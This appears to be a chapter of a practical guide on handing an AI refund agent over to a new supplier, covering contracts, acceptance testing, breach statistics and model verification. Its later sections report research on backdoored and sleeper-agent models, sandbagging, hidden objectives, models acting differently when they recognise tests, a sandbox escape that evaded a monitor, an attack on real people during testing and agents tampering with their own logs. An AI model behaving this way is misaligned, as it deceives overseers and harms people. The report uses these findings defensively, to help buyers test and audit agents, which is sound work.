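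The retailer therefore negotiates an exit agreement. The outgoing supplier keeps ownership of its prompt but gives the retailer a copy that it may use, including with another supplier. The outgoing supplier also exports the saved notes and logs, and its supervisors spend ten paid days answering questions. It deletes its own copies only after the retailer confirms in writing that it can read everything. The retailer now has little to bargain with, so it has to pay for help it could have included in the original price.

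The contract with the incoming supplier is better. It sets out the agent's authority, including the £200 limit and the ban on legal advice, and the supplier warrants that the agent will comply. The retailer receives the current prompt, settings and logs every month, so it would lose at most a month of changes if the supplier collapsed.

The contract also divides responsibility. If the agent gives a customer legal advice, the incoming supplier pays, because it controls the prompt and chose the model. If a £900 refund goes through without approval, the retailer bears the loss, because the limit is now in its own payment system. The retailer must also still repay the customers whom the old agent wrongly refused because they had paid with gift cards. Under the exit agreement, the outgoing supplier reimburses the retailer for the cost of finding these customers, but not for the refunds, which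 the retailer owed anyway.

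## Testing the agent before accepting it

The parties agree on an acceptance test in advance, and the agent must pass it before the receiving organisation takes responsibility for the agent. The test can find a breach before a customer does, whereas the incoming supplier's warranty gives the retailer someone to claim against afterwards. The tester turns each constraint in the register into test cases, runs them on the old and new agents, and compares what each agent did in the connected systems. The new agent then works on live cases without any power to act.

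### Why one successful run proves little

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so an agent can refuse a request and then grant the same request five minutes later. Turning the randomness down doesn't make the agent fully predictable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, with the randomness set to zero for every model that had the setting. Agents that could do a task still often failed it on another attempt.

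A recorded success also tends to overstate how well the agent performs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) looked at 180 recorded passes on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing computer commands. Over five runs, 68 of the 180 moved into a different score band, and every model's recorded runs were better on average than their repeats. A supplier's sales demonstration is probably a recorded pass of this kind.

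Mayer Brown suggests that contracts require an agent to meet statistical thresholds for accuracy and speed across an agreed set of cases. An agent could meet both thresholds while violating its constraints, so contracts also need separate thresholds for compliance with those constraints.

### What current benchmarks show

The best-known public tests of this kind are based on tau-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes a company's records under a written policy. They often report pass^k, the share of tasks on which all *k* runs succeed. Other benchmarks check whether the agent broke a rule while reaching the right result.

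| Benchmark | Basic score | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench: airline, shop and telecoms customers | Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds in 90% of runs | It succeeds three times out of three on 82% of tasks |
| tau-knowledge: bank customers, with 698 policy documents to search | GPT-5.5 succeeds in 37.4% of runs | It succeeds four times out of four on 20.6% of tasks |
| AutomationBench-AA: office work across several applications | Gemini 4 Neon completes 94% of objectives | It scores 79.3% when any violation reduces a task's score to zero |
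| CXBench: customers in six regulated industries | Seven models reach the right result in 69.3% of runs | They also follow the required process in 13.8% |

The first row comes from *GRADUS* (2026) and the second from *𝜏-knowledge*, a test by Sierra, the company behind tau-bench. When Sierra released the test in March 2026, the best model succeeded in 25.5% of runs. By December, Qwen3.8 Max led with 51.3% on the same banking tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*. Sierra and Artificial Analysis may have used different set-ups, so the two scores are only roughly comparable.

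The third row is from Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. In September, GPT-6 Astra completed every objective without a violation on only 41.6% of the 657 tasks, the best result that Artificial Analysis highlighted.

The gap is widest in the last row. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that correctly files a customer's dispute with a bank but omits a notice that US rules require. The grading is strict, since one failed finding fails the whole process, and Yu, Zhang and colleagues don't claim that each failure would be illegal. Even so, a company that checked only results would have wrongly accepted four in five of its successful runs.

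These benchmarks suggest that a receiving organisation shouldn't expect a perfect record from any model, and should decide before testing how many breaches of each rule it can tolerate. None of them tests a particular company's agent in its own harness.

### Turning each constraint into cases

The register gives at least one test for each constraint. Acceptance needs many more, and of different kinds. For the refund limit they might look like this:

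| Kind of case | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted request | A £35 refund for a late parcel |
| Plain breach | A £900 refund that nobody has approved |
| Boundary | Refunds of £200 and £200.01 |
| Pressure | The customer claims that a manager agreed to the refund on the phone |
| Unfinished approval | The manager hasn't replied, and the customer asks again |
| Split request | Five refunds of £180 on one order |
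| Rewording | The same request as a polite letter and as an angry text message |

Approval cases deserve particular attention. *Bank-World* (2026) tested four models in 1,600 attempts at simulated banking work, and agents sometimes made payments while approval was still pending. Requests split into several steps need their own test cases because even a perfect check on each step can't detect a total that breaks the policy (*Compositional Policy Violations*, 2026).

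A tester can find weaknesses with little effort by rewording the agent's instructions. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handled technical faults well, such as a tool timing out, but many did worse when someone rephrased the instructions. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends metamorphic testing, which compares the results of two runs. For example, if the tester changes only the customer's name, the refund should stay the same. If it changes, the tester knows something is wrong without needing to know the correct refund.

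The test should include permitted requests, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. On AutomationBench-AA, Gemma 3 27B, a small, older model that presumably attempts very little, has one of the lowest violation counts, at 0.00 per task.

They also test the new supplier's safeguards. In an experiment in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), a checking program had to approve each change to a shop's orders, but it read only the first 800 characters of each message. In one case the order's status appeared at character 950, so the program rejected a legitimate change five times and the customer got nothing.

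### Running the old and new agents side by side

The tester should give both agents the same cases, on a copy of the company's systems filled with invented customers. The tester should reset the records before every run, because otherwise the first agent's refunds will change the second agent's case. The tester should also rerun the old agent, even if last year's results exist, because its vendor may have changed something since. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, ran its baseline agent in the same queue as every candidate.

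| Old agent | New agent | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | Complies | Moves on |
| Complies | Breaks the rule | Looks for what enforced the rule in the old deployment |
| Breaks the rule | Complies | Asks whether anyone relies on the old behaviour |
| Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule | Checks the case and the rule before blaming the agent |

Comparing the old and new agents case by case can reveal a difference that is not clear from their totals. Suppose each agent runs once on the same 500 hard cases. Both break a rule in 20 cases, only the old agent does in 3, and only the new one does in 13. The totals are 23 breaches for the old agent and 33 for the new one. If these totals came from two separate sets of cases, a gap that large would arise by chance about 17% of the time. But the 20 shared failures don't help show which agent is worse. Among the 16 cases where the agents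 differ, a split as uneven as 3 to 13 would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

### Comparing actions as well as words

Many companies use a second language model, called a judge, to read an agent's conversations and pass or fail them. Im tested how well this works on 2,160 conversations from tau2-bench. The judge agreed with the benchmark's own score, which compares the final database with the correct one, on only 56.2% of them, though it looked dependable because it gave the same verdict twice on 98.2%.

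The judge was worst at catching the most dangerous failure in a transfer, which is the agent changing a record that it should have left alone. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations and found 11 with this failure, such as a booking cancelled against the airline's policy. The judge passed all 11, apparently because the conversations ended politely. A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, still passed 6. When Im gave it the airline's policy, it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right.

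A simple program caught all 11 without using a model, by checking whether the case called for a database change and whether one took place. A receiving organisation can build this check from its tool logs, provided someone marks in advance which test cases call for a change. The program doesn't check whether the change was correct. It missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which people found something wrong with the agent's decision to change or not change a record, mostly because the agent made an expected change with the wrong details or at the wrong time. For a refund, the check should therefore also compare the amount, the order and the account.

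*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) fails an agent for trying a forbidden action even when the tool refuses it. In a transfer, it's better to record blocked attempts separately, because a blocked £900 refund shows both that the payment limit works and that the agent can't be trusted without it.

Some constraints, such as the ban on legal advice, limit what the agent can say, so people have to read its replies to check them, and those reviewers need clear criteria before they start. Im's two reviewers agreed on only 65% of conversations when they judged whether the agent had followed the policy, and on 74% after they met to settle what the question meant.

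### How many runs are enough

If an agent complies with probability *q* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all comply is *q*^*n*. For an agent that complies 99% of the time, the chance that all 100 runs in a test comply is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A supplier that may retake this test twice without changing the agent has about a 75% chance of passing at least once.

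To show with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below *r*, the test has to be long enough that an agent with a rate of *r* would pass it no more than 5% of the time. With no breaches allowed, that means

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *r*).

| Claim to support | Runs needed with no breach | Runs needed with at most one breach |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 breach in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| Fewer than 1 breach in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

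A good agent can fail such a test through bad luck. One that breaks a rule once in 2,000 runs meets the 1-in-1,000 standard, yet it has a 78% chance of at least one breach in 2,995 runs. The longer test, which allows one breach, only lowers its chance of failing to about 69%. The supplier therefore needs an agent that breaks the rule far less often than the threshold allows, or a threshold that the parties have set with this risk in mind.

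Comparing two agents takes more runs, because both rates are uncertain. For breach rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with average *p̄*, the usual formula for the number of runs on each side is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives 80% power, so the test detects a real difference of this size four times in five. Telling a 1% breach rate from 2% takes about 2,300 runs on each side. Larger differences take fewer runs. The gap that Kang and colleagues measured between Gemma and GLM, 2.9% against 6.2%, would take about 625.

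Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, argues that besides pass and fail, such a test needs an "inconclusive" verdict for when there are too few runs to decide. A contract should specify who pays for the extra runs. Bhardwaj also uses a sequential test, which checks the evidence after each run and stops once the evidence is clear enough. This cut the number of runs by 78% in experiments with Bhardwaj's own tool.

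The computing may be inexpensive. The 7,605 runs in Bhardwaj's paper cost $227 altogether, and Im's 2,160 customer-service conversations cost about $88 including judging, though these mostly used cheap models. For a complex agent, Bhardwaj estimates that 5,000 runs at $5 to $15 each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. For an agent that answers complaints, the larger expense is probably the people who write the cases and read the replies.

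A few dozen well-chosen requests, rather than thousands of runs, can test a limit that software enforces, because the payment system applies the same rule to every request. The retailer can save its effort for constraints marked "prompt only".

### Why repeats don't replace varied cases

These formulas assume that every run is an independent draw from the cases the agent will meet. Thirty runs of one complaint mainly show how the agent handles that complaint. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, the baseline agent tried each of 128 coding tasks eight times. It failed 83 of them every time and solved 10 every time, so for most tasks a ninth run would have added almost no information.

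The tau2-bench scores have the same pattern. If Claude Opus 4.5 had a 90% chance of success on each attempt, independent of the others, it would pass all three attempts on about 73% of tasks. The actual figure was 82%, because its failures cluster on certain tasks.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures this clustering with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of all variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. A standard formula then converts *n* cases, run *T* times each, into an equivalent number of independent runs:

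*nT* ÷ (1 + (*T* − 1) × ICC).

Suppose a supplier runs 100 complaints 30 times each and reports 3,000 clean runs. With an ICC of 0.5, those runs provide only as much information as about 194 independent runs, and the 1-in-1,000 claim needs 2,995. In the coding study the ICC was about 0.66, judging by its figures for variation within tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows the same error in a simulation with 20 tasks. When each repeat is treated as a new task, the calculated margin of error shrinks with every run, although the real uncertainty is still that of 20 tasks.

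Repeated runs help find cases the agent handles inconsistently, and they reduce the effect of chance on a comparison. The analysis should still count all runs of a case as one piece of evidence. Im does this by calculating the difference between two conditions for each task and testing those differences. Goyal and Ray likewise averaged all the results for a history before comparing histories. Reworded versions of one complaint are close to repeats, so they should also count as a single case.

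The breach rate also depends on the mixture of cases tested. In Im's experiment, agents without extra safeguards made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline conversations but 0.8% of shop conversations, possibly because the airline tasks included many more requests that the agent had to refuse. A test full of pressure cases will produce a higher rate than ordinary work, so the tester should report results for those cases separately from results for a random sample of past complaints.

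### Live cases without power to act

Invented cases cover only situations that somebody thought of. In the last stage, software copies each real customer's message to the new agent while the old agent continues to serve the customer. The new agent can look things up, but when it tries to change something, the software records the attempt and returns a made-up confirmation. Staff then compare the recorded attempts with what the old agent did. Real messages also look less like a test, which matters because some models can recognise when they are being tested.

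The new agent should have read-only credentials. If the harness alone prevents payments, a fault in it could cause duplicate refunds. The new supplier also needs a lawful basis for receiving real customers' messages before this stage begins.

The comparison becomes less reliable as a conversation goes on. Suppose the old agent asks for a photo and the new agent would have asked for an order number. The customer sends a photo, which doesn't answer the new agent's question. The comparison is therefore fairest up to the first point where the two agents differ, and staff have to read and judge the rest.

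Recorded incidents can supplement live cases. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that replays chosen parts of an old run from the record, such as tool call results, while new code handles the rest. A company could use this to put the new agent in a situation where the old one made a mistake. The evidence is thin so far, because Chawla and Koul tried the software on six incidents with simulated model responses.

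The length of this stage depends on how rare the important cases are. By the 3 ÷ *p* rule from the log sampling, a type of complaint that makes up one in 200 cases has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 600 live cases. Seasonal work may not appear in a trial of reasonable length, so the tester has to take those cases from old logs. An agent that passes can receive real powers in stages.

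### Who should write the tests

The receiving organisation should control the test and set the pass thresholds, because it will be responsible for any harm the agent causes. The incoming supplier knows its agent's weak points best, but it gets paid when the agent passes. The old agent's supervisors can contribute cases that caused trouble, and the outgoing supplier can add its list of known failures. The incoming supplier should review the test format and a sample of the expected answers, so that it can object to any case that has no correct answer.

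If the supplier sees all the cases, it can tune the agent to them without meaning to cheat. An engineer who adds a sentence to the prompt after each failure will eventually pass every case, but the agent may be no better with new ones. Research leaderboards have this problem too. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the examples built into the agent included cases from the test.

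The usual defence is to keep some cases secret, as Artificial Analysis does with all 657 AutomationBench tasks. The receiving organisation can give the supplier a practice set that covers every kind of case and keep a separate set for the acceptance test. After a failure, it shows the supplier a few of the failed cases, retires them, and retests with new ones. It therefore needs a reserve of unused cases from the start.

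Both sides should fix the cases, thresholds and exclusions before anyone sees a result. Goyal and Ray fixed theirs in a digitally signed file before collecting their main data. They also tested the test by checking that scores fell when they removed the agent's memory, and their checks uncovered four bugs. Bhardwaj's way of checking a test is to damage the agent on purpose. For example, if a tester deletes the ban on legal advice from a copy of the prompt and the copy still passes, either the test is too easy or the model avoids legal advice without being told.

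### When the old agent fails too

A test case that both agents fail may be faulty. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists tasks in the original tau-bench whose expected answer broke the airline's policy, such as cancelling a cheap ticket without a qualifying reason. An agent that followed the policy would have failed those tasks.

The rule may also be unclear. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined tau3-bench, a later version with changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks. Under one ambiguous clause, which nobody rewrote, the expected response is to permit a workaround in one task and refuse it in another. A company that finds such a rule should decide what it means, correct the wording and run both agents again.

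If the old agent fails a test case, and the case and the rule are both sound, it has probably been breaking the rule in real work. Someone should search its logs for people who were harmed. The receiving organisation then has to decide whether the new agent must do better before acceptance. "No worse than the old agent" is a fair standard for speed or tone but a poor one for a legal duty, because a breach harms the customer even if the old agent did the same.

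The supplier can reasonably object if it agreed a price for matching the old agent. The contract should therefore specify which constraints have a fixed threshold, which have one based on the old agent's results, and who pays for improvements. If the organisation temporarily accepts a known failure, the register must include a signed entry with a date for fixing it.

### The refund agent: a pass rule for each constraint

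In the invented example, the retailer writes the test with the outgoing supplier's supervisors. The incoming supplier sees 100 practice cases and the rules below, but not the acceptance cases.

| Constraint | Cases | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| Give no legal advice | 473 different questions about customers' rights, many from people who argue back | At most one reply that states what the law entitles the customer to |
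| Pay no refund above £200 without human approval | Requests sent straight to the payment system: £200, £200.01, £900 with approval pending, £900 with approval, and five of £180 on one order | No order receives more than £200 without approval, and the permitted refunds go through |
| Have no access to card numbers | Every kind of query that could return an invented customer's card number | The database refuses all of them |
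| Take no action on account 58213 | Requests for £40 on an invented account with the same hold, by email and chat | No payment, and every message reaches the legal team that day |
| Refuse to help with fraud | "Not delivered" claims for parcels with a signature, and 200 other dishonest requests sent to both agents | The order system rejects every signed-for claim; the new agent helps with at most four more of the 200 than the old one |
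| Filter abusive requests | 100 threats and 200 angry but harmless complaints | Every threat reaches a person, and at least 190 harmless complaints get a proper answer |
| Ask for a photo of damaged items worth more than £50 | 299 different damage claims for such items, many worth only just over £50 | No refund without a photo |

The retailer uses a separate set of 300 ordinary complaints to check that the new agent still does its job. The new agent may resolve at most 15 fewer of these than the old agent. Another 12 complaints involve gift cards. The old agent refuses all of these because of its known defect, so the retailer ignores those results and requires the new agent to handle all 12 correctly.

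In the first test, the new agent gives legal advice in nine of the 473 replies. The incoming supplier rewrites the instruction, and the retailer tests the agent again with 473 unused questions. This time one reply breaks the rule, so the agent passes. The result supports a breach rate below 1% for questions like these. About one complaint in 40 raises legal rights, so the retailer can expect bad advice in fewer than one complaint in 4,000, and it accepts that risk.

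The new agent then spends two weeks reading live complaints without a payment token. Staff review every case in which it would have acted differently from the old agent, and find several customers who would have received two refunds for the same order. These customers had written twice, and the old harness merged duplicate messages before the agent saw them. Nobody had listed this as a constraint. The payment system wouldn't have stopped two refunds of £40, because together they are below £200. The incoming supplier adds the same merging step, and the retailer adds a row to the register with a test that sends two messages about one broken kettle and checks that only one refund is issued.

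## What testing cannot show the receiving organisation

The retailer found the duplicate refunds only because some customers happened to write twice during a two-week trial. A longer trial would find more such problems, but no amount of testing can fully establish whether the model is the one the vendor promised, whether the agent behaves in ordinary work as its documentation and test results suggest, or whether the model contains behaviour that no test case will trigger. Each of these questions needs different evidence. For example, a correctly signed model file can still contain hidden behaviour, and a cheaper model that the vendor has quietly substituted may still handle refunds well.

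### Checking which model is running

A vendor's server normally attaches the model's name to each reply, but the name is only a label. There are three stronger checks.

An organisation that receives the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can check the developer's digital signature on the file. The developer signs the file's checksum with a private key, and the receiving organisation recalculates the checksum and checks the signature with the developer's public key. A valid signature proves that nobody has changed the file since the developer signed it, but the file may already have been unsafe by then. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which makes the developer's signature invalid. A seller that has fine-tuned a model therefore has to sign the result itself, and the buyer can rely only on the seller's account of how it made the model.

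A signature on a file doesn't show what a distant server is running. Hardware attestation can, if the vendor offers it. Some processors run software in protected memory and report what they loaded:

1. The customer sends a random number, so that the vendor can't reuse an old report.
2. The processor calculates a checksum of the loaded software, adds the random number and signs both with a key that the manufacturer built in.
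3. The customer checks the signature, then compares the checksum with the one published for the expected software.

If the checksum covers the weights as well as the program, the report identifies the model, but the customer still has to trust the processor. In 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract signing keys from recent Intel and AMD server systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which a vendor running its own servers has. Attestation therefore protects better against an outside attacker than against a dishonest vendor.

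The remaining method compares outputs, and needs only the interface. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin sent the same prompts to two services, A and B, many times and measured how closely the replies matched. They then calculated

*d* = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).

If both services run the same model with the same settings, *d* should be close to zero. To see how large *d* could be by chance, the tester pools the replies, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates *d*. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the method detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin used it on 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave measurably different outputs from Meta's published weights. A vendor may have compressed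 the model to run it more cheaply, so a difference doesn't prove fraud.

Customers of a closed model have no published weights to compare it with. They can save its replies on the day of the acceptance test and compare new replies with them every month. This would reveal a later change, but not which model the vendor supplied at the start. The prompts should look like ordinary work, because a dishonest vendor could recognise a fixed set of test prompts and send only those to the promised model.

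| Check | What it proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed file | Nobody has changed the file since the key's owner signed it | Whether the file was safe, and whether a server is running it |
| Hardware attestation | A genuine processor loaded particular software, and sometimes particular weights | Whether that software is safe, and whether someone has stolen the processor's key |
| Comparison of outputs | Two services differ on the prompts tested | Whether they differ on other prompts, and why |

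### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the backdoor from their largest models. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour could make the problem worse by teaching them to recognise the real trigger more precisely.

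A backdoor is part of the model's weights, so nobody can simply read it, whereas a false entry planted in an agent's memory is text that someone can find and delete. An outsider may also be able to plant a backdoor. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to give a model a simple backdoor, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. Their backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, so it may take more documents to plant one that is more useful to an attacker.

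Guessing a trigger at random is usually hopeless. If the trigger is a phrase of six words, each from a list of 2,000, there are about 6.4 × 10^19 possible phrases, and a tester trying a million every second would need about two million years to try them all. It makes more sense to try triggers that would benefit somebody, such as a date after the sale, the name of the seller's director or the buyer's own company name.

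#### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a model can contain a backdoor that no practical test can detect. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that decides loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by slightly changing its details.

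To do this, the company adds a check for a digital signature hidden in small details of the application, such as the last digits of its figures. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it gives exactly the same answer as a model without the check. To find an application on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Even a tester who sees one altered application can't use it to make another.

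The proof assumes that the attacker controls the training, that the signature scheme is secure, and that the tester has realistic computing power and sees only inputs and outputs. Someone with the weights might notice the added check. In a second result, even a tester with the weights and the training data can't detect the backdoor, but that proof covers much simpler models than today's language models and also assumes that a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve. Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) later built a cryptographic backdoor into a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and designed it so that even someone with the weights couldn't trigger it without the key.

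A receiving organisation can't rule out a backdoor by testing an agent through its interface if a skilled trainer wanted to hide one. This doesn't make a backdoor likely in any particular agent. A limit that another system enforces, such as the £200 refund limit, holds even if the agent has a backdoor.

### How well auditors find planted behaviour

Most planted behaviour is less well hidden than the theory allows, and researchers have measured how often auditors find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's main experiment. The researchers gave a model documents about invented flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it also exploited others it had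 only read about. They also trained it not to admit this objective.

Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the training documents, examined the model's internal signals and looked for prompts that produced revealing replies. The fourth team had only the interface and didn't find the objective. One team is too few to measure how much the access mattered, but most customers have the same access as the fourth team.

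Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to an AI agent equipped with auditing tools. The agent found the root of the problem in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many attempts. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models for such tests, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country. On these models, an auditing agent did best with tools that needed only the interface, especially tools that had another model write varied prompts. Tools for reading the model's internals, which require the weights, helped less than tests of the tools alone had suggested, so the weights are useful only to auditors who know how to use them.

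Some detection methods look for backdoors directly. Microsoft's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes a scanner that does this. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner extracts those examples and reconstructs the trigger from them. It detected 36 of 41 backdoored models whose trigger always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner needs access to the model's weights, and a backdoor with more varied effects would be harder to find.

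In an auditing game published in December 2025, AISI tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. One team trained models to sandbag, and the other couldn't reliably tell them from honest models. A little extra training brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

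In these experiments there was something to find, whereas most agents that change hands probably have no backdoor. Suppose one model in 1,000 has one, and a scanner catches 88% of them but also flags 1% of clean models. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

(0.001 × 0.88) ÷ (0.001 × 0.88 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8%.

The true false-alarm rate could be well above 1%, since 13 clean results are compatible with a rate as high as 20%. A buyer should respond to an alarm by investigating rather than cancelling the purchase.

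### When a model recognises a test

A model can also pass a test because it recognises that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. A model can consider this possibility and still behave as it would have anyway, so the figure doesn't mean that 96% of the results are false.

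There is less evidence about how much recognising a test changes behaviour. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal signals during its own audits. In 43% of transcripts, a judge model found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little about how the choices changed, or by how much. A reader therefore can't tell how much to discount the audits.

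*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

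#### The effect on acceptance results

Suppose an agent breaks a rule at rate *t* when it treats a case as a test and at rate *w* when it treats the case as real work. If it treats a share *s* of the test cases as tests, the acceptance test measures

*s* × *t* + (1 − *s*) × *w*.

With peralice's two rates and a share of 90%, the measured rate would be 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34%, or about 10%, while the rate in live work could be 34%. More test cases would make the 10% estimate more precise but no closer to the live rate. An ordinary complaint is much less suspicious than peralice's task, so the gap for a refund agent may be far smaller, but its size would have to be measured.

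Comparing the new agent's test results with the old one's doesn't reliably show which is safer in use. If the new model recognises tests more often, it can look safer than the old model without being safer.

The tester can reduce the problem in several ways:

- Build cases from real complaints, with believable names and order histories. A customer called "Test User 7" gives the test away.
- Run some cases twice, once with an added line saying that this is a test. If the agent behaves better with the line, the other results may also be too favourable. If nothing changes, the agent may simply have recognised the test both times.
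- Keep checking the agent's live work after acceptance.
- Count every breach, even if the agent's reasoning describes the case as artificial.

A security incident at AISI in July 2026 shows why the last rule matters. During a test of its hacking ability, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. A supplier therefore shouldn't be able to excuse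 a failed test case because the agent thought the situation wasn't real.

#### Why reading the agent's reasoning may not help

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a reviewer might check it for signs that the model suspects it is being tested, but customers often can't see the full text. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic's interface has a setting that returns it, OpenAI's returns only summaries, and Google's programming interface returns only a signed code. Government testers may also lack access. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had the full reasoning of three Anthropic models but not of GPT-5.

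The text is also becoming less informative. AISI warned of this in May 2026 in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report based partly on 25 expert interviews. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. It also reports that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

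In another AISI test, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried. Earlier models had managed less than 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

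OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs. A receiving organisation should therefore store its logs where the agent can't change them. It should also rely more on records from connected systems, such as the payment system's list of refunds, than on the agent's account of its work.

### The access METR asks for and what customers get

Independent evaluators want to see much more than a customer can. In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to their training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, published its approach to risk assessment on 14 October. A developer may remove confidential information from a METR report, but METR may disclose the removal and whether any finding depended significantly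 on the missing material.

Two of METR's reports on Anthropic show how much access can vary. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

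Better access for an evaluator therefore doesn't always give readers more evidence. A buyer who reads the November assessment has to trust METR's judgement where Anthropic removed the evidence. METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A customer usually gets the interface, some logs and whatever the contract provides. It can't inspect how the vendor trained the model or what happened in internal tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that as models get better at recognising evaluations, tests through the interface become less reliable for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. This helps the receiving organisation,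 which can examine its own controls completely.

It is also unclear how much auditors could prove with full access. Apollo Research proposes that evaluators test developers' specific safety claims. A few days earlier, Cotra (2026) had warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't usually structure their claims clearly enough to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. A company taking over an agent has an easier task, because someone can check a clear claim like "The agent can't refund more than £200 without approval" in an afternoon.

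The receiving organisation can borrow METR's rule about missing evidence. If a seller commissions an audit of an agent, the sale agreement can require the auditor to state whether the seller withheld or removed any material, and whether the audit's conclusions depend on that material.

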